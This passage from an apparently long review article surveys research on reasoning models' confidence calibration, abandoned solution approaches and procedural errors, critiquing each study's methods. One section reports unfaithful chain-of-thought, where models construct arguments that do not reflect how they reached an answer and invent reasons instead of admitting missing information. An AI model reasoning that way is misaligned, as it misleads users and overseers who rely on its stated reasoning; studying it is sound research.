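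Reasoning barely improved the smaller models' accuracy on SimpleQA, and R1-Distill's expected calibration error (ECE) got worse. R1-Distill also declined far fewer questions, with 76 across SimpleQA and a second factual test, compared with 2,492 for Qwen2.5-32B. On the questions that only R1-Distill attempted, its accuracy was 3.7% and its ECE was 0.717. These extra attempts only partly explain the worse calibration, because ECE also rose from 0.591 to 0.640 on questions that both models answered. R1, which is far larger, improved on both kinds of task, although it also declined fewer questions than V3.

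*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same pair of models and found that the reasoning model was better calibrated on factual questions. This contradicts the rule that the previous results suggest, that reasoning improves calibration on deduction and harms it on knowledge, at least in smaller models. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B had nearly equal accuracy (72.7% and 71.8%), but the reasoning model's ECE was 0.042 and the chat model's was 0.129. On NonambigQA, a harder factual set, the reasoning model was less accurate (49.1% against 51.7%) but still better calibrated.

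Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their chat counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their main tables give identical figures for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so there may be only 30 independent comparisons. Reasoning models still do better overall when those two are excluded.

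### Which part of the trace helps

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's traces, gave them back to the model, and asked it again for an answer and its confidence. One version left out the model's discussion of its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed or rephrased expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 cut the alternatives and the backtracking, leaving a direct argument for the final answer.

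| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without discussion of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives did the most damage, while removing the explicit discussion of confidence made little difference. Without expressions of doubt, the model stated 95% or 65% confidence for nearly every TriviaQA answer. This worsened its ECE, but the two values separated right from wrong answers well enough to raise AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. The expressions of doubt therefore affected how high the stated confidence was more than which answers received higher confidence.

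Accuracy hardly changed in any of the edited versions, so exploring alternatives corrected few answers on these questions, but it did make the final confidence more accurate. A recheck can be useful without changing the answer if the model lowers its confidence when it considers a serious alternative. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill keeps the same correct answer, Cleisthenes, throughout its trace. Its confidence rises when it recalls a supporting fact, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rejects him.

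Yoon and colleagues also stopped traces at intervals and asked the models how confident they were. Calibration generally improved over the trace for reasoning models but not for chat models. The researchers then gave chat models three sample traces from R1-Distill to imitate. On TriviaQA this lowered the ECE of GLM-4, an open Chinese model, from 0.150 to 0.029, so better calibration doesn't require reasoning training. However, forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait," to a finished trace did not reliably improve calibration.

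### Larger reasoning budgets

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested whether reasoning for longer makes a reasoning model better calibrated by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. Their results are mixed, although they conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. Averaged over all the tests, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the high budget raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

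The main evidence offered for growing overconfidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning budget. On these, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because the questions were selected for wrong answers, accuracy is zero and ECE equals the average stated confidence, so any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. The same rise on questions that the model always got right would count as an improvement. The result shows that extra reasoning made o3-mini more confident in answers it never corrected, which is a bad sign for its rechecks, but it doesn't show that calibration got worse overall.

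In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess the confidence labels, from "low" to "very high", that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had attached to its findings. Accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a short reasoning budget. It was down to 35.7% at 768 tokens and back at 41.7% at the largest budget, 24,576 tokens. On average, the guesses were 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens.

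A model can overrate the evidence for a climate finding and still have low confidence in the label it chose. The study did not measure confidence in the chosen label, so it is only indirect evidence about a model's confidence in its own work. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints the labels next to the findings, so the model could also have found the answers in its search.

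### How a wrong first guess gathers support

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism they call hypothesis lock-in. The opening words of a trace commit the model to a hypothesis. The model then predicts each later word from text that already contains the hypothesis, so supporting sentences become more likely than contradicting ones. By the time it states its confidence, the model has already written a long, consistent argument. That argument may contain no new evidence, because the model would have written an equally consistent one for a wrong hypothesis.

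Suppose that 60% of a model's first hypotheses are right and that it never abandons one. If it states 70% confidence after a short trace and 95% after a long one, its overconfidence grows from 10 points to 35 although its answers stay the same. Under the odds rule for rechecks, the extra text has a ratio of 1, so it should not have changed the model's confidence.

In an example from Hiremath and Hiremath, Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. The correct answer is no, since all dogs are mammals and all mammals are animals, but not all animals are dogs. The model answered "yes" with confidence 1.0, both when told to answer directly and when told to reason briefly first.

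However, their data give the theory little support. They varied the amount of reasoning only for this small chat model, using prompt instructions on 47 trick questions. Only 42% of the responses were usable. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most, so the model often did abandon its first answer. Overconfidence fell from 0.493 to 0.245, with a temporary rise in between. They base their case for drift on ECE, but the reported values run from 0.015 to 0.104. Each is smaller than the overconfidence at the same budget, which is impossible under the paper's formula.

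The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues is better evidence for this kind of mechanism. Removing the alternatives from a trace leaves only support for one answer, as in a locked-in trace, and this made R1-Distill almost four times as miscalibrated on TriviaQA. The experiment also suggests that longer reasoning should help when the added text tests the answer against alternatives. Adding more text in favour of the answer would probably raise confidence whether or not the answer is right.

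### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Yoon and colleagues' main result compares reasoning models with chat models, while Mei and colleagues gave the same model more or less time to reason. A model can benefit from learning to reason without benefiting from being pushed past the point where it would have stopped. Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower confidence, especially in R1. When the model chooses the length of a trace, harder questions probably produce longer ones, so length indicates difficulty in a way that a budget set by the experimenter does not.

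The type of task explains some of the rest, but dividing tasks into knowledge and deduction is too crude. R1-Distill was better calibrated than its chat counterpart on TriviaQA and NonambigQA but worse on SimpleQA, although all three test knowledge. They differ greatly in difficulty, with the model answering 73% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, 49% on NonambigQA and 7% on SimpleQA. When the model has partly learned an answer, weighing alternatives can reveal how uncertain that answer is. When it has learned nothing relevant, a long trace may only make a guess look well reasoned. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though it fits Mei and colleagues' finding that ECE fell where reasoning raised accuracy and rose where accuracy had levelled off.

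Zeng and colleagues found that R1 improved on factual questions, while the smaller reasoning models mostly did not. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with model size.

The timing of a question about confidence affects the results more than its wording. Asking for a probability instead of a percentage changed little in Zeng and colleagues' tests, and Mei and colleagues' four prompts gave similar results. Asking for confidence in a separate turn, after the answer, had large and inconsistent effects. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on the AIME from 0.752 to 0.289 and raised R1's on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551. Those changes are as large as many of the differences the studies attribute to reasoning.

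Mei and colleagues gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model, which had to judge the original answer without replacing it. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE. A request to find flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and R1, especially on SimpleQA, where their first estimates had been far too high. The same request made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident and nearly doubled the share of its answers in the 90–95% confidence band. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model told to look for flaws may lower its confidence in everything, which reduces ECE on hard questions without separating right answers from wrong ones. On StrategyQA, an easier test, the harshest version of the request slightly increased the average ECE.

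### Training models to state their confidence

The final-answer reward described earlier does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to print a confidence with each answer, and then trained them further with a reward for correctness. Both models' ECE rose on all four tests. On the mathematics test, the smaller model ended with an accuracy of 78.9%, an ECE of 0.211 and an AUROC of 0.502, which together imply that it stated close to 100% confidence for almost every answer.

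This seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly improved calibration. A possible reason is that Finlay and colleagues' models printed a confidence during training. When a solution is right, the reward reinforces everything in it, including a confidence of 100%.

CALIBER changes the reward to score two confidences, one the model states before it reasons and one it states after it has answered. The target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the target is 0.25 for all 16. The target for the second is 1 if that particular attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward falls by the square of the difference between each confidence and its target. The model also earns points for a right answer and for the correct format.

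The average squared penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the actual probability of being right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 90% gives a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.33. Stating 60% gives a penalty of 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.24, which is the lowest possible average.

On the mathematics test, CALIBER lowered the 7-billion model's ECE to 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best rival training method, and raised its AUROC to 0.806. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. Finlay and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on this same test, which may make all the methods look better than they are. The tests outside mathematics avoid that problem, and on these CALIBER gave the 7-billion model the lowest ECE of any method, at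 0.093 on GPQA, 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA. With the 30-billion model, CALIBER also had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA, but a rival method had a lower one on SimpleQA. The 7-billion model was still very overconfident on SimpleQA, where it answered 5% of questions correctly.

The 30-billion-parameter model's results on the mathematics test show why ECE needs a second measure. CALIBER and a rival, CoCA-lite, had nearly the same ECE, at 0.022 and 0.023. But CALIBER's AUROC was 0.797, while CoCA-lite's was 0.508, so CoCA-lite's confidence scores were barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

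The change from the first stated confidence to the second also directly measures what the reasoning added. Outside mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Both changes are in the correct direction, but a full trace of reasoning and checking raised confidence in right answers relative to wrong ones by only 8.6 points.

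Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identify an obstacle to all training of this kind. They sampled answers from three small open models, including Qwen3-8B, and the models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of them. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces, and they prove that the push towards or away from a number is proportional to how often the model produces it. After they trained Qwen3-8B with a calibration reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

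Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that problem and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The training examples contain every target value equally often, so the model learns to state low confidence too. It learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the right ones, to avoid imitating mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that, across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage to five reinforcement learning methods reduced calibration error and improved the separation of right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed similar.

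## Changing method in the middle of a solution

Considering alternatives made R1-Distill's stated confidence more accurate, but it can also lead a model to abandon an approach that would have worked. A reasoning trace often contains several approaches to one problem, with words like "alternatively" where the model switches. Switching makes sense when the model has found an error in its current approach or has run out of ways to continue. The change is unjustified if the approach was sound and the trace showed no error in it. Underthinking is the habit of abandoning promising approaches before it is clear whether they work. Models can also switch too little. On the USAMO game problem, most kept trying to prove that the wrong player wins.

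### Promising ideas in wrong answers

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term and tried to measure the habit. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the AIME, GPQA and the hardest level of MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

They first split each trace into "thoughts", stretches of text that each follow one approach. To do this, they read some of QwQ's traces and collected expressions that can mark a change of approach. They then used Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from Meta, to find such expressions in every trace and classify each one as a real change or a habit of style. The real changes became the boundaries between thoughts.

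On the 2024 AIME, wrong answers contained 418% more changes of thought and 225% more tokens than right ones. One of QwQ's wrong answers contained 25 thoughts. In the first, QwQ compared the two given equations to those of ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11), which Wang and colleagues consider a sound start. It then dropped the idea, wrote about 7,270 more tokens, and ended with a guess that its reasoning did not support.

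Frequent changes could also mean that a model doesn't understand a problem and is trying anything it can. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues used two other reasoning models to judge whether each thought could lead to the correct answer. Each judge was given the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and rated its confidence on a scale up to 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2. By this test, over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought.

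The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer came after the first correct thought:

underthinking score = average over wrong answers of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ all tokens)

In the ellipse example, the first thought ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the underthinking score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A wrong answer with no correct thought scores 0, because the model had no correct thought to abandon. On the 2024 AIME, the average score was 0.37 for R1, 0.65 for QwQ and 0.76 for an earlier preview of R1, though R1's average comes from only eight wrong answers. On the other two tests, R1 was more accurate than QwQ but had a higher underthinking score, so more accurate models do not always score lower.

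### Whether switching causes the failures

Hard problems may cause both the switching and the failures. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It changes method twice on every easy problem and gets 90 right, and it changes method 12 times on every hard problem and gets 20 right. Switching makes no difference to success within either group. Yet the 110 right answers average 3.8 changes and the 90 wrong ones average 10.9, almost three times as many.

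The results on MATH-500 fit this explanation, because every model changed its approach more often as the problems got harder. Wrong answers on the AIME had about 5.2 times as many changes of approach as correct ones, but they were also about 3.3 times as long, so they changed approach only about 1.6 times as often per token.

Difficulty doesn't explain everything, because shorter attempts were more likely to be right even on the same problem. Wang and colleagues also tested laconic decoding, in which a model answers the same problem several times and a program picks the shortest answer. With four attempts, this raised QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 38.4% to 47.0% and R1's from 73.9% to 81.4%. But long traces with many switches could be a result of failure, since a model can stop once it finds a solution and may keep trying new methods until then.

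The claim that models dropped good ideas depends on judges who knew more than the solver did. Someone who knows the answer can more easily see which ideas lead to it. Whether an idea counted as good also depended on the judges' stated confidence, and nobody checked whether the original model could have finished the solution from the point where it dropped the idea.

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 90 final thoughts whose correctness they knew. The judges accepted 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 18.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose a wrong answer consists of ten equally long, useless thoughts, and the judges' errors are independent. The chance that the judges accept at least one thought is 1 − 0.818¹⁰, or 87%, and the average underthinking score is 0.52. Judging errors alone could therefore produce results close to the published ones. Errors on thoughts about the same problem are probably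 not independent, which would lower both figures. Some of the abandoned ideas were surely good, but the 70% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many.

### A penalty on switching

An experiment that reduces switching gives more direct evidence of its effects. A language model picks each token by giving every possible token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues' thought switching penalty, or TIP, lowers the logits of words like "alternatively" near the start of each thought. They chose to subtract 3 for the first 600 tokens, which divides the odds of a switching word by about 20. A word that had a 20% chance of coming next then has a chance of about 1.2%. After 600 tokens, the penalty stops until a new thought begins.

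The table shows the effect of the penalty, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words without penalty | Switching words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-Preview, hardest MATH-500 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-Preview, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
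| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five cases, which is some evidence that the models switched too often. But the largest gain, 5.8 points, came in the case where the number of switching words fell least. R1 wrote 59% fewer switching words and gained one point, about ten more right answers in 960 attempts. If R1 had been abandoning a good idea most times it switched, removing more than half of the switches should have helped more.

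Chance may account for part of the gains. Wang and colleagues chose the strength and duration of the penalty by trying 20 or more combinations on older AIME problems. The reported accuracies ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% and varied irregularly as the penalty lasted longer. Simply telling R1 to complete every idea had little effect on switching and lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

### Shifts of strategy during training

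In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy that improve a model's results. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as R1-Zero and tested them every 50 training steps, collecting over a million traces. They tested all three models on MATH-500 problems, and the smallest also on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out.

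A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had an explicit sign of reconsideration, such as "wait", followed by a real change of plan. For example, switching from prime factors to Euclid's algorithm while finding the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is a shift, but correcting an arithmetic slip is not. A program searched for the signs and GPT-4o judged whether the plan had really changed, with doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict of human readers on 18 of 20 traces. However, pairs of readers agreed with each other only 70% of the time, so what counts as a change of method is partly a matter of judgement.

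Shifts in method appeared in 6.31% of traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in the rest, but this comparison is misleading because about five-sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate (20.1% against 9.6%), although the difference was not statistically clear when attempts at the same clue were compared.

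The mathematics results are more informative. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a regression to compare attempts at the same problem, which removes the effect of some problems being harder than others.

| Model | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Raw difference | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.7% | 14.4% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 28.2% | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
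| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.7% | 28.2% | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

Problem difficulty explains between half and four-fifths of the raw link between switching and failure, at least in these models, but a gap of 5 to 8 points remains. This gap does not prove that switching did harm, since a model may be more likely to switch when an attempt is already going badly. But it is evidence against the idea that the typical switch is a moment of insight.

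### The definition of an "aha" moment

A shift that helps once could be luck, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro set three conditions for an "aha" moment on a particular problem at a particular stage of training:

1. At every earlier stage, the model nearly always failed the problem.
2. At every earlier stage, it rarely shifted strategy on that problem.
3. At the current stage, attempts with a shift succeed more often than attempts overall.

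Few cases met all three conditions. Across all tasks, the test selected 1.79% of Qwen2.5-1.5B samples. In a separate search for the best thresholds on mathematics, it selected at most 0.57% of the combinations of problem and training stage.

In one such case, the model had to find the smallest possible value of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. Its first approach led to an infinite value. It then wrote "Instead, let's consider another strategy", used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and gave the correct answer, 64. This was the only one of eight attempts that included a shift or succeeded. The success rate was therefore 100% with a shift and 12.5% overall, which easily meets the third condition. However, one success in eight attempts is weak evidence that the shift caused the success.

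The definition is also too narrow to show whether changing method is useful. Its second condition excludes any problem on which the model had often shifted before, even if those shifts helped. The regression is better evidence about ordinary changes of method.

### Reconsideration on request

Models may also change method at the wrong times. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was less likely to change method when its entropy was higher. In the most uncertain fifth of its traces, those with a change of method were still 7.4 percentage points less accurate than the others.

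They then prompted the reconsideration themselves, querying the model again after its first answer with an added line: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. In a breakdown by uncertainty, accuracy rose 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth and 5.8 points in the rest.

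A second attempt therefore helped most where the model was least certain. Not every model benefited. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points on a smaller sample, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2. Earlier chat models had similarly lost accuracy when Huang and colleagues asked them to review their answers. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the added sentence from that of a second attempt. The prompt limited each answer to 750 tokens, so the second pass doubled the number of tokens the model could use.

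### Why one study finds switching common and the other rare

QwQ averaged 16 switching words per attempt at an AIME problem, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found a shift in only about one trace in 16. The 750-token limit explains part of this difference. On the AIME, QwQ wrote a switching word about every 460 tokens and R1 about every 580, so at those rates a 750-token answer has room for about one switch.

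The two studies also used different models. Wang and colleagues studied models with extensive reasoning training, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave ordinary chat models up to 1,000 steps of it. Lu and colleagues had found hardly any reflective phrases in models from the same families as these chat models. Different definitions also contribute to the gap between the figures. Wang and colleagues counted every change of thought in a trace, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked whether a trace contained at least one shift, which required both an explicit sign of reconsideration and a substantial revision.

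d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested R1 itself on MATH-500. Their detailed results show shifts in about 5% of its traces, although their main text gives a range of 0 to 0.25%. R1 answered only about 53% of the problems correctly in this test. Wang and colleagues measured 92.5% for R1 on the hardest level of the same set. Strict matching of answers may account for some of the difference, but R1 was probably not reasoning at its usual length, so the low rate of shifts says little about its normal traces. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026.

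### Changing the argument to keep the answer

A model can also change method between two questions, with no sign of it in either trace. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of mirrored questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". In each pair, one answer must be yes and the other no.

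One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. In the published example, it instead argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

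Neither trace contains a "wait" or an abandoned approach. The change is still unjustified, because the model dropped a sound method without finding anything wrong with it. Asking the reverse question reveals the problem, but a recheck within one trace probably would not, since the argument in that trace leads to the answer given.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran each question ten times on 15 models and set three conditions for counting a pair of questions as unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across the group of similar questions. The correct answer to the question with lower accuracy had to go against that leaning.

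GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions remained ambiguous after filtering, so some of the few pairs found in the models with the lowest rates may not be real cases. Claude's rate was slightly higher with a budget of 64,000 tokens, because it gave made-up reasons for a yes or no where it had previously responded that it lacked the information.

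A model may give inconsistent answers because it changes its argument or because it recalls different facts when the wording changes, such as two release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to classify the unfaithful pairs. Among the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, the median share with a change of argument was 45%. The median share with a change of argument and no change in the facts was 18%, so differences in recall cannot explain those pairs.

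It is less certain whether the model leans towards yes or no before it starts reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of this leaning in the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. This suggests that the model sometimes produces an argument for an answer it was already likely to give, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

### Choosing which switches to prevent

Wang and colleagues' penalty discourages all early switches, including those that would rescue a failing attempt. Later methods try to prevent only unjustified switches, so they can also be used to test how common those switches are.

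*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to decide whether the solver should return to a thought it has dropped. When the solver writes a word like "alternatively", a process reward model scores the thought it has just left. If the score is above 0.7, the program goes back to the end of that thought and adds a sentence prompting the solver to explore the idea further. It can do this up to three times per problem.

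With SmartSwitch, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reported score on the 2025 AIME rose from 30.0% to 53.3%, and QwQ-32B's rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. Choosing which switches to intervene at seemed to be essential. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 20.0% to 36.7% with SmartSwitch but fell to 18.9% when the program intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three interventions.

Other results in the paper make these gains hard to accept. All five models did best on the 2024 AIME with a threshold of exactly 0.70. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 73.3%, below the 79.5% it scored without SmartSwitch. A real effect would probably change more gradually. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as averages over 32 attempts, yet every SmartSwitch score on the AIME equals a whole number of problems out of 30. This would be unlikely for averages and suggests single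 attempts, in which a few lucky answers make a large difference. Three other reward models, one of them about ten times as large, raised the 1.5B model's score only to between 21.1% and 24.8%.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, used a better test of whether a dropped thought was promising. They gave the model the question and the thought, made words such as "wait" and "but" almost impossible to write, and let it continue to a final answer. If that answer was correct, they counted the thought as promising. Unlike Wang and colleagues' judges, the model had to finish the work itself without seeing the correct answer.

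They then trained the model on pairs of continuations from the same point. The preferred continuation finished the promising thought, and the other was the model's original text after it dropped that thought. Training raised the preferred continuation's average probability per token relative to the other's, so the shorter text had no automatic advantage. The table compares this method with two that act on every switch, using average accuracy over three mathematics tests and one coding test.

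| Model | Unchanged | Reflection words suppressed | Switching penalty (TIP) | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7% | 75.9% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 87.8% |

SteadyThought did best for all four models and shortened their traces by 19–35%. The training also worked on Chinese problems, although its examples were in English, so the models had learned more than to avoid certain English words. The gains are modest, however, and most of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from the coding test. TIP also gained 9.3 points on that test while barely changing the length of the answers, so the unchanged model may have had an unusually poor result there.

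Some switches are worth keeping. Suppressing reflection words throughout the trace lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy on the AIME from 60.4% to 49.2%, though this prevented rechecks as well as changes of method. Peng and colleagues also collected first thoughts that another model had judged wrong and made their models continue from them. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in 23.5% of cases before training and 26.6% after, and the smallest model improved from 13.2% to 20.3%. Training the models to persist with good ideas had not made them worse at abandoning bad ones, but they still failed to recover from most wrong starts.

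SteadyThought removed between 4% and 20% of each model's errors, which suggests that unjustified switches cause fewer of these models' errors than Wang and colleagues' 70% figure implies. The true share of errors due to such switches could be higher if training missed many of them, or lower if some of the improvement came from shorter traces, which are less likely to run out of room before reaching an answer.

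Many of the other switches seem to have wasted tokens without affecting the result. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's answers became 64% shorter after training, while its accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.7%. The test for promising thoughts is weak on problems this easy for the model. A model that solves nearly all of them will usually reach the right answer from any reasonable start, so a correct continuation doesn't show that the dropped thought was especially good. A stricter test would compare how often the model succeeds when it continues the thought, when it follows the switch, and when it starts again from the question alone. The switch hurt the result only if the model succeeds more often by continuing the thought than by following the switch.

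## Mistakes in carrying out a known procedure

A model makes a procedural error when it picks a sound method and keeps to it but makes a mistake in carrying it out, such as miscopying a number or skipping a case. Researchers study these errors with tasks where the method is not in doubt, such as tracking a list through a series of swaps, working out what a program prints, or counting. A computer can supply the correct state after every step, so researchers can find exactly where the work went wrong, which is much harder when the error is a gap in an olympiad proof.

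### How one misplaced number spreads

Suppose a model has to sort the list 4 1 3 5 2 by swapping neighbours, and writes out the list after each swap. Its only mistake is at step 2, where it swaps the intended pair but also copies the last two numbers in the wrong order.

| Step | Positions swapped | List the model writes | Actual list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4 1 3 5 2 | 4 1 3 5 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 4 3 5 2 | 1 4 3 5 2 |
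| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 3 4 5 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 3 2 4 5 | 1 3 5 4 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 5 3 4 2 |

Steps 3 and 4 each correctly change the list from the previous step, so the 2 and the 5 stay in each other's places until the end.

The obvious recheck, comparing the last written list with the target, passes, and so does redoing steps 3 and 4 from the written lists. To find the mistake, the model has to redo step 2 or replay all four swaps from the start without using its written lists, and it may misread the same numbers again. Counting the pairs that are in the wrong order would be a better check. The starting list has five (4 comes before 1, 3 and 2, and both 3 and 5 come before 2), and swapping two neighbours can correct only one pair, so four swaps cannot sort this list.

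### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, drew wide attention to failures on long procedures. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four kinds of puzzle and checked the moves with simulators. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

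The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. Near the size at which this happened, they also began to write shorter traces, although they had room for longer ones. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help, which suggested that the models were failing to carry it out. On easy puzzles, they often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, the traces contained no correct solution that a recheck could have recovered.

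Lawsen soon objected, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the test had confused several kinds of failure. A 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, which would not fit into the limit of 64,000 tokens even at two tokens a move. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models did well.

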